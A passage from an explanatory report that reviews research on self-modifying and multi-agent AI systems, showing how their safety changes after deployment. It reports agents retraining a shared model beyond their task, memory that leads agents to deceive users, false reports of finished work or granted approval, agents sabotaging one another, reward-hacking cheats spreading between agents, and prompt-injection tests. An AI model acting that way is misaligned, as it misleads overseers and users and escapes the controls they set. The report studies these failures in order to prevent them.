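Weights are harder to inspect and repair than memory or tools. An agent can change them by training the model on new examples, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) studies models that edit their weights directly. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that people can reverse a change to text but cannot precisely undo a change to weights. An operator who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them, but loses anything useful the model has learned since.

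Asking an agent what it has done is a poor substitute for checking. In *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents, several agents reported finishing tasks that the state of the computer showed they had not finished.

### A coding agent that retrained its own model

In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the AI security company Irregular studied a system that used copies of one open-weights model (a model that people can download and run on their own computers). One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same saved weights.

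The application translated plain English into "kelp", a fictional query language. For example, it was supposed to turn the request "in table rows add rating minus 1.09 as a new column" into this:

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The application scored 0% on a held-out set of kelp queries, so any later success would have to come from something the agent did.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular didn't mention training, weights or deploying a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for evaluating it, training software and the weights, and it could deploy a new model.

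The agent traced the problem to the shared model. It fine-tuned the model, training it further on additional examples, and replaced the old version. The application now ran on the new model, as would every future copy of the agent.

An agent could have tried to fix the application without changing the model, perhaps by adding a description of kelp's grammar to the text the application sends with each query. People could read that description, and it would affect nothing else.

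Whether agents chose to retrain the model depended strongly on their abilities and the options available. They were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when Irregular gave them a clear way to fix the application. Capable agents proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update, from training the model to deploying it.

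Retraining can change much more than the answers an agent set out to fix. Irregular showed that a retrained model could memorise sensitive information and repeat it later, even after it lost access to the source. In another demonstration, self-modification removed a learned refusal. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

The agent in this system could change both the application and the model, and the new model could go into service without separate approval. The weights were not part of any protected core. The agent could evaluate its work, but a test of kelp translations would not reveal that the model had started complying with requests it used to refuse.

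These results apply most directly to organisations that run their own models and give an agent access to the weights. Many agents use a model that another company hosts, so they can't replace it, though they can change their own memories, tools and instructions.

### Safety scores before and after self-modification

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how self-modification affects an agent's safety. They use "misevolution" for self-modification that leads to unintended and harmful results, and they looked for it in weights, memory, tools and workflows (the sequences of steps by which a system calls its models and combines their answers).

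The weight tests used models trained by Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and learns from whether the solutions work. They also used SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks based on its recent failures. The memory tests used SE-Agent, an unrelated coding agent that draws lessons from its past attempts. The workflow tests used AFlow, a program that searches for arrangements of steps that score well on coding problems.

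| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, 7-billion-parameter coding model | Refused to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, 14-billion-parameter coding model | Refused to write malicious code | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Weights | SEAgent | Completed unsafe computer tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
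| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | Refused to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Declines on broader tests were smaller. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses from the four Absolute-Zero models fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

A developer who tests an agent before release implicitly predicts that later versions will behave similarly. That prediction would have been badly wrong for SE-Agent. In a test of malicious code, the agent refused 159 of 160 requests before it had any memories, but only 87 after three rounds of fixing ordinary software problems. After those rounds, it produced successful harmful responses to 33 requests, and its other 40 responses were neither refusals nor successes.

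The decline in safety could be gradual or sudden. In the Absolute-Zero models, safety fell steadily over 200 training steps. Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent with a memory and tested it every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until the test at round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. A forecast based on the first 50 rounds would have missed the collapse.

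A test of the same weakness covered seven models and 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a written history of earlier actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one case, the history favoured reassurance, and the model told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the models chose an action that suited the past ratings but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases. Without the history, none of the models did this.

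The researchers had written those histories themselves. In one of their live simulations, the customer gave a sales agent high scores only if the agent lied about what a drone could do. These experiments are good evidence that models follow bad lessons in their memory, but weak evidence about how often real customers would teach them such lessons.

### Why the new workflow refused less often

AFlow had changed the workflow by replacing a single attempt at each problem with three attempts and a step that chose among them. None of the new steps was harmful by itself, but Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to prefer more detailed answers, including harmful ones.

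A rough calculation suggests that most of the drop was predictable. Suppose each of the three attempts has a 36.3% chance of producing a refusal to a malicious request, the same as the original workflow, and the final step picks a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals. If the attempts are independent, the new workflow will refuse with probability 0.363<sup>3</sup>, or about 4.8%, which is close to the observed 5.6%. Three attempts by one model are unlikely to be fully independent, so some of this agreement may be luck. Still, the workflow was short and readable, and someone looking for this problem could have found it before running any tests.

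### Tools that agents write and borrow

Shao and colleagues tested tool-making with 25 pairs of tasks and eight models. In one pair, the agent first had to extract an archive into a folder, and could save the program it wrote as a tool. It then had to extract another archive that might contain a file designed to end up outside that folder. A tool that doesn't check where each file will go can work correctly in the first task and still be dangerous in the second.

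The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In roughly half of the unsafe cases the saved tool had a flaw, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Reading the tool's code would therefore have revealed only some of the problems.

In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. The test measures how well models inspect other people's code, and the models had not modified themselves beforehand. It is still relevant to self-modification because an agent that adopts a malicious tool may keep using it.

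*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models reused a saved tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and adopted malicious projects in 82% to 95%. The report gives the rate of unsafe reuse before self-modification as zero, but an agent with no saved tools can't reuse one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same agents would have written equally unsafe code from scratch.

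### Memories of harmless work

Liu and colleagues also repeated the memory test with 40 cases. Accumulated memories made 10 of the 11 models less safe. In the customer service cases, for example, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four areas, with or without memories.

The report came from the same laboratory as *Your Agent May Misevolve* and shared some of its authors, so it was not an independent replication. Zhao and colleagues, at other institutions, provide a better check. Their agents collected memories only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing simulated household chores. The researchers then tested whether the agents would carry out harmful requests.

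All seven models became less safe on all three sets of tests. On a test of harmful tasks in a web browser, GPT-4o went from carrying out 37% of the tasks to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%. Memories can therefore make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less safe, even though it had a perfect score in the other laboratory's cases.

Longer inputs can make a model perform worse, which might have explained the effect, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with the memories and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the memories evidently mattered more than their length.

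The researchers attribute the problem to memories of successful work, which mostly record how to get things done and rarely when to stop. An agent that remembers how to light a stove safely may use the same steps when someone asks it to start a dangerous fire. Adding more memories made the problem worse, even though each was harmless by itself.

Greater competence also caused part of the decline in safety. Zhao and colleagues examined household cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, changed mainly because the memories corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had previously avoided harm partly because they could not complete the task.

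In a more realistic version, the agents received both harmless and harmful requests. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the decline in safety but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests. A developer could therefore predict the direction of both effects without knowing which requests an agent would get wrong.

### OpenClaw agents on Moltbook

In some experiments, self-modification did not make agents less safe. The February 2026 report by Liu and colleagues also studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can operate programs, edit files and browse the web. OpenClaw can edit the text file, called SOUL, that contains its main behavioural instructions. Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where such agents post messages and vote on them.

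In one experiment, OpenClaw agents used Moltbook for 48 hours. The agents ran on four models and started with SOUL files that encouraged low, medium or high caution. They could make edits without anyone's approval, and they saved what they learned in six forms, including new notes, changes to Python code, and edits to their SOUL and skill files. This makes changes harder to monitor, because a person who checks only the SOUL file will miss the rest.

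The agents differed greatly in how much they changed. Those running on MiniMax-M2.1 edited their SOUL files often, while those on less capable models read posts without altering their own instructions. A file that called for high caution made agents much less likely to edit it, so the starting instructions, which people wrote, helped determine how much the agents later rewrote.

To test safety, the researchers took the SOUL file of one MiniMax agent that had started at the medium level. They gave its original and edited versions to all four models, and then exposed each model to 30 web pages with hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent:

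| Model | Successful attacks with the original file | Successful attacks with the edited file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The edits may have helped because security advice was common on Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness. Liu and colleagues suspect that human interference produced this unusual mix, so agents might learn something quite different on another site, or on Moltbook at another time.

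The result doesn't contradict the findings on memory, because the agents had learned different things and faced different tests. The customer service agents learned from histories that rewarded bad decisions, and the researchers tested whether they would repeat those decisions. The Moltbook agent was tested on whether it could resist attacks after reading many warnings about them. An agent could easily become both harder to hijack and more willing to give away refunds.

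The Moltbook evidence is also much more limited. It comes from one edited file, which three of the four models had no part in writing. The researchers did not test the other five forms in which agents had saved information. For two of the models, the improvement was a single attack out of 30. The experiment supports the claim that self-modification can leave safety intact, but not that it usually will.

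### Which findings have been replicated

The effect of memory has the strongest support. Two separate groups found it, using different memory systems and tests and more than 20 models in total. They disagree about its size, which seems to depend heavily on what the memories contain. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 683 papers, also report that experience from harmless tasks can make agents less safe in the web and household settings tested so far.

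The findings on tools come from one laboratory, which used the same number of cases in both rounds of tests. The workflow result comes from one model and one optimised workflow. The evidence on weights is somewhat broader, because Shao and colleagues tested several training methods and Irregular separately found that retraining could remove a refusal. But agents that decide to retrain a shared model without being asked have so far appeared only in Irregular's setup.

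The studies of memory, tools and workflows all used models older than the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models might be better at ignoring a bad lesson, or better at acting on it. Irregular found that capable models proposed retraining without any hint, which is a reason not to assume that greater ability will solve the problem.

### Gaps in the instruction and failures of prediction

Irregular's agent followed its instruction, which specified a result but not a method, much as the pump controller's valve rule leaves half of its table undetermined. Retraining the model was one way to get that result. Anyone who had listed what the agent could access would have known that retraining was possible, but not how likely it was. The decision to retrain therefore reflects a gap in the instruction more than a failure of prediction.

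Filling that gap would not have made the consequences predictable. Even if the operator had explicitly asked for a retrained model, that model could still have stopped refusing something it used to refuse, and someone who checked only its translations would not have noticed. Chen and colleagues make the related point that a change's success on one task doesn't authorise the agent to apply it everywhere. In Irregular's system, nobody had decided that every other service should use the model the agent had trained to fix one application.

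One way to tell the two problems apart is to add the missing instruction and see whether the behaviour stops. Liu and colleagues did this by reminding agents that outside code might be unsafe. The share of malicious projects that Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted fell from 86% to 3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 95% to 3%, so the missing instruction explains most of these two models' failures. For Doubao Seed 1.8, a ByteDance model, the share fell only from 88% to 83%, so most of its failure had another cause.

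Instructions did much less to correct the effects of memory. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9% of requests for malicious code, up from 54.4% without that instruction but far below the original 99.4%. In the newer tests, a similar reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but left them at 100% in customer service, and the people who wrote the reminder could not reliably predict where it would work.

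Operators can predict what an agent will modify more reliably by restricting its access than by carefully wording its instructions. If an operator makes the weights read-only and the agent cannot change its own permissions, the agent cannot replace the weights, however it interprets its task. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model at all, and how people evaluate and approve the result.

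An operator can't protect memory in the same way without losing its benefits, but can check each change instead. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log, testing changes before they take effect, and saving earlier versions so that people can restore them. But Lin and colleagues found that the security scanner in Hermes, an open-source agent framework designed around self-modification, blocked only 1 of 40 attacks that used self-modification.

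Removing a bad change may leave its effects in place. If a customer service agent has saved a note about a successful refund and later used it to write a general procedure for complaints, deleting the note won't delete the procedure. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well people can repair such later changes, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

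## Agents that delegate subtasks to other agents

Delegation can make an agent harder to predict even if the agent itself stays the same. How much harder depends largely on what it delegates.

### Handing over an action or a goal

Falcone and Castelfranchi, two researchers in Rome, developed a theory of delegation for software agents in the late 1990s. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, they call the agent that hands over a task the client and the agent that takes it on the contractor. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only carries it out. In open delegation, the client specifies a result, or an action in general terms, and the contractor has to work out the rest.

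Suppose the pump controller delegates a task to a second system. The instruction "Run the pump for ten minutes, starting now" is closed, meaning that anyone who reads it knows what should happen. "Keep the tank below its high mark until morning" is open, since the second system might run the pump once for an hour, run it six times for ten minutes, or shut the inlet and not pump at all. An instruction can also leave open whether to act, as in "run the pump if necessary".

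Clients leave the details of a task to a contractor partly to save effort, but also because they often lack the local, up-to-date knowledge needed to specify the task fully. In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that delegation "cannot be fully specified" if it is to make use of what the contractor knows.

A contractor may also depart from the client's literal request in order to be more helpful. It might drain a second tank that is nearly full, reach the requested water level by a different method, or leave the tank alone because the pump is overheating, which protects an interest the client hadn't considered. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept the drawback that a more capable contractor is more likely to choose a solution the client didn't expect.

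If the contractor delegates part of the work to a third agent without fully specifying how to do it, the three may carry out a plan that "nobody knows fully", although at least one agent knows each part. The client can check the work itself, leave that to the contractor, ask another agent to do it, or let the work go unchecked. On this theory, a contractor's autonomy grows as the client specifies less, checks less and leaves it more decisions.

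### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes open delegation in a commercial product. A lead agent plans how to research the user's question and saves the plan, because the model loses the earlier part of its working text once the text exceeds 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one part of the question. The subagents search the web in parallel and report back, and the lead agent decides whether to do more research. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

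For example, one test was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent could divide the companies among its subagents, and together they found the answer. A single agent ran its searches one at a time and did not find it.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. But teams used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a public test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage therefore probably came from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

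In early versions, the lead agent created 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Vague briefs caused other problems. When the lead agent told its subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. All three had followed the brief, which didn't specify which shortage to research or how to divide the work.

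Anthropic's engineers responded by telling the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. They also added rules about effort, such as one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, or two to four subagents for a comparison. These instructions specified the delegation more fully but not completely, since the subagents still chose what to search for.

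During a run, the lead agent could change the plan, the number of subagents and their briefs, and it decided when the findings were good enough. The models' weights and the engineers' instructions stayed fixed. Between versions, the engineers edited the instructions and kept changes that improved results on a small set of realistic questions, at first about 20.

Anthropic reports that small changes to the lead agent in its multi-agent system could "unpredictably change how subagents behave", and that agents could take different valid routes from the same starting point. Its engineers therefore mostly graded the final answers instead of checking for expected steps. Automated grading missed some problems that human testers noticed, such as the agents' preference for websites written to rank highly in search engines over better but less prominent sources.

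### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same tools, prompts and computing budgets, across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

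The researchers used these results to build a statistical model that predicts team performance. It picked the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. The model is therefore much more reliable for choosing a team than for forecasting how well that team will do.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that one agent matched or beat five kinds of team when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning, except when the single agent had become bad enough at using the information in its context.

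Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, try to calculate when that exception applies. In their model, an agent makes more mistakes as its working text grows. Handing the job to a fresh agent solves this, but the handoff note may leave out something important. They illustrate the trade-off with an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. With figures they chose for the example, a fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, a single agent fails on about 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th, and each handoff has about a 2% chance of spoiling the result. If each agent in a team handles five transactions, those figures give these chances of getting the whole ledger right:

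| Transactions | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% (no handoff needed) |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on a real language model. They measured how quickly a single agent got worse and how much each handoff reduced performance. Before running a team of agents, they used these measurements to predict that it would start to outperform the single agent at about 10 transactions. Their predictions held up fairly well. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. However, they didn't test ledgers short enough to find the actual crossover, and they used only one task and one model.

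In an extreme case of delegation, Meyerson and colleagues had agents solve a million-step puzzle without an error. Each agent made a single move, and several agents voted on every move. This is close to closed delegation, because a one-move subtask leaves the agent almost nothing to interpret. Open-ended research can't be divided so finely, because nobody knows the steps beforehand.

### A chain of ten subtasks

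Suppose a job consists of ten subtasks, an agent does each one as intended with probability 0.95, and the job succeeds only if all ten do. If failures are independent, the probability of success is:

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

The job therefore fails 40% of the time, eight times as often as a single subtask. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that this multiple cannot exceed the number of subtasks if failures are independent. For the job to succeed 95% of the time, each subtask would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

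Checking helps a great deal. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses this formula for the quality of work after a checker has corrected some of the errors:

quality after checking = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

Here *s* is the agent's own success rate and *c* is the share of its errors that the checker catches and corrects. If *s* is 95% and *c* is 80%, each subtask succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and all ten succeed about 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that checking also helped in practice. Compared with a single agent, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central agent that checked the work amplified them only 4.4 times. These figures are based on errors in the records of the agents' work, not on the number of failed tasks.

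A checker can also make an agent look better than it is. If the agent's own success rate falls from 95% to 90%, the rate after checking falls only from 99% to 98%. Someone who sees only the corrected work may not notice that the errors have doubled and would badly overestimate how well the agent would do without the checker. Azevedo calls this "masking" and recommends recording the agent's uncorrected success rate separately.

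These calculations assume that failures are independent, but agents in a team often run on the same model and read the same brief. At the opposite extreme, one misunderstanding might cause every failure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten agents misread the same word, and otherwise they all succeed. Each subtask still succeeds 95% of the time, but so does the whole job. The usual calculation would underestimate the chance that the whole job succeeds, and greatly underestimate the chance that every subtask fails. If failures were independent, all ten subtasks would fail about once in ten trillion jobs, but here they fail once in 20.

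Shared causes also make checking and voting less useful. If three independent agents each have a 5% error rate, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.7% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes it is wrong 5% of the time. Similarly, a checker that runs on the same model as the worker may miss the errors the worker is most likely to make. Anchan and Sen represent this by reducing the checker's catch rate in proportion to its dependence on the worker, which is a hypothesis they did not test. If the dependence is one half, a catch rate of 80% becomes 40%:

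| Ten subtasks | Each succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, no checking | 95% | 60% |
| Independent failures, checker catches 80% | 99% | 90% |
| Independent failures, checker effectively catches 40% | 97% | 74% |
| One shared cause of every failure, no checking | 95% | 95% |

Copies of a model behave alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In another test, agents sharing a limited system all sent requests many times a second to try to get their jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but the group made the system almost useless. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because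 they will have different histories and run on different models.

To use the formula 0.95<sup>10</sup>, someone needs to know how often each agent fails and how often the agents fail together. Testing each agent separately measures only the individual failure rates.

### Instructions that weaken along a chain

An instruction can also change as agents pass it on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which each handoff loses 3% of what the person intended, so 14.1% is gone after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is an assumption, and the example is simplified because it treats intent as shrinking evenly, while in practice some parts of an instruction survive much better than others.

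*EAIR* (2026), a study of simulated office work, followed a manager's message through several agents. At the first handoff, 93.8% of the summaries omitted the manager's expression of uncertainty, but the scope of the task changed in no more than 3.3% of cases at any handoff. In one run, agents passed on a requirement for approval until the last one merged the documents and wrote that somebody had given the approval, although nobody had.

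*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how requirements can stop being treated as binding when one agent hands work to another. In one example, an agent wants to send a summary to an outside company, but the security team has not approved it. A reviewing agent correctly identifies the problem. The handoff note then describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, so the next agent doesn't treat it as a condition and sends the summary.

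The researchers ran 1,296 cases in which the reviewer had identified the problem correctly. When the next agent received the original requirement, it never took the forbidden action. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2% of the notes had weakened or lost the requirement, and the agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Notes that left the problem for somebody else weakened the requirement less often (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). These rates depend partly on the researchers' instructions, which told the agent to trust the note and not to stop for mere caveats.

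Restoring the full requirement to a set of damaged notes cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Making the agent look up whether it had permission before acting had the same effect, even with the notes left damaged.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that long chains of delegation weaken human control because agents can together set goals that no person chose. An agent that chooses how to reach a given goal has what they call solution autonomy, and one that chooses its own goals has the stronger property of goal autonomy. For example, a person might ask agent A to reduce a factory's water costs, and A might tell agent B to find a cheaper pumping schedule. B chooses only how to meet the goal that A set. But no person chose B's goal, so A and B together have set one of their own goals, even though neither did so alone.

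If B then asks agent C to find out which alarms interrupt the pumping, and C asks agent D to test the system with those alarms off, each request is a plausible step towards fulfilling the one before. The person's instruction still partly specifies the final result, but it affects D's goal only through the choices of A, B and C. Miehling and his co-authors conclude that the instruction constrains these intermediate goals less and less as the chain grows. People couldn't monitor all these goals as fast as the agents work, and if another agent did it, somebody would have to monitor that agent.

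Miehling and colleagues offer no measurements. The handoff experiments partly support them, since requirements and doubts often disappeared within a few steps. But in the office study, the scope of the task hardly changed, so a longer chain doesn't weaken every part of an instruction equally.

### Limits that don't depend on the instruction

The argument is about what people ask agents to do, but people can also limit what agents are able to do. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, and never any that the agent itself lacks. The second limit is much like requiring that Knight Capital's child orders never trade more shares than the parent order. Separate rules could further limit which permissions an agent may pass on.

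In the factory, A might have permission to read the pump's records and change its schedule, but not to change its alarms. B, C and D then can't turn off an alarm either. Unlike the person's instruction, this limit does not weaken as the chain of agents gets longer.

Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, calls a system "bounded" if it may plan and delegate but people fix in advance what it can see, which tools it can use, what it can do and when it must stop. An agent assigned a task in such a system can't turn itself into a manager of other agents. Alglave thinks even this is hard to achieve at present, because language models can disregard their instructions and don't reliably separate instructions from other text. Ordinary code outside the model therefore has to enforce the limits.

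In one of its 2026 tests, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others, but they had enough access to interfere with one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging their work, for example by disabling their accounts. Copies of one model, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or did not end. Permissions that protected each agent's account would have prevented some of the sabotage, even if nobody had predicted the conflict.

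Permissions don't solve the whole problem, however. An agent whose job is to send summaries needs permission to send them, so a simple limit wouldn't have stopped the unapproved summary. The permission would have needed a condition, such as "only if the security team has recorded its approval", and somebody would have had to think of that condition beforehand. Agents may also pursue subgoals that are within their limits but are useless or that the person would have rejected. Miehling and colleagues are therefore probably right that a person's purpose can be lost along a chain of agents, but that doesn't mean every restriction must be lost too.

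### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents also influence one another without being told to, because they read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether this spreads cheating, running 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (each working session counts as one agent). Vaid preregistered each experiment's design, main outcome and predictions before running it.

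Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. For example, if the problem were to add two numbers, the test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway, or stop and report the faulty test. An agent could also cheat, which the instructions explicitly banned, by adding a line that returned 5 whenever the inputs were 2 and 2.

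In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because one of those tests was wrong, the check accepted cheating solutions and rejected honest ones.

Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, as did 4% of agents in teams whose records contained only honest work. But 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted cheated too. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model tested and in two open models, though its size varied. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

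Agents might have copied the cheat because the label seemed to permit it, or because the code showed them how to pass. Vaid separated these explanations by changing the label but not the code. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The label therefore mattered, but most agents still copied a cheat they knew had been penalised. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

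The instructions could lead agents to cheat even when they had no example to copy. When agents working alone read that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated among agents in teams with an empty record, whose instructions lacked that statement.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round. The share of other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments that controlled what each agent saw. Together, the comparison and those experiments make a strong case that the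 cheating spread.

Cheating did not always carry over to later problems. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents worked on a second problem in the same conversation as the first. Of those whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

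Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. In the networks, warnings held the cheating rate to 12%, compared with 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once the system had labeled a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. Paglieri and colleagues found a similar problem among research agents at Google DeepMind. According to tbreak, a technology site, about 24% of the agents objected to a cheat that was spreading through a shared library, but they had no way to stop it.

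Unwanted behaviour may already be spreading between agents outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which it seems to have spread through a message board, but cautions that the agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

### Why testing agents one at a time misses this

The shared record changed during Vaid's experiments, but no agent changed its weights or the rule against cheating. A flawed automatic check determined which work was labeled "accepted".

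Suppose a developer tests the model alone, finds that it cheats 7% of the time, and plans to use it in teams of 16. If the agents acted independently, the developer would expect about one cheat per team, with a 69% chance of at least one (1 − 0.93<sup>16</sup>). But if the system accepts that cheat and the other 15 agents see it, about 14 of them will cheat in the next round, going by Vaid's 94%. The single-agent test accurately measured how often the agent cheats when it has no cheat to copy, but not how often it cheats after a teammate has.

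The independence assumption fails here because one accepted error makes further errors more likely. Missing a single early cheat can therefore do more damage than a checker's average catch rate would suggest. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

Testing a whole team can also miss the problem if no agent cheats during the test. In one experiment with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. A tester would have to plant a cheat to find out how such a team would respond to one, as Vaid did in most of the experiments. All of the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, so they don't show how often a first cheat would arise in ordinary work, or whether other kinds of rule-breaking spread as easily.

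## Rules for AI systems that change after approval

A regulator usually approves a product on evidence about one version of it. That evidence may no longer apply if the product keeps learning after it goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell medical devices, has been working on this problem since at least 2019. It addresses the problem by reviewing some of a device's future changes together with the device.

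### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. The FDA's examples range from look-up tables to complex classifiers. The fixed pump table is therefore locked, as is a neural network with frozen weights if its output is repeatable.

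An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. It first learns, for example from new cases added to its training data, and then an update puts the new version into use. The same scan could therefore produce different results before and after an update. Developers may want an algorithm to adapt so that it improves with more data, or so that it suits one hospital's patients or one doctor's preferences. Copies of the same approved device that adapt to different hospitals or doctors will come to behave differently.

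Manufacturers could already change a device after approval, but they generally needed a new application if the change significantly affected the device's performance or safety, altered its intended use, or substantially changed its algorithm. This works well enough for occasional updates, but a device that significantly changed itself every week would need 52 applications a year. If the FDA instead approved the device once and let it change freely, the evidence behind the approval would soon apply only to a version no longer in use. By 2019, the FDA had approved several AI devices, but typically only ones with locked algorithms.

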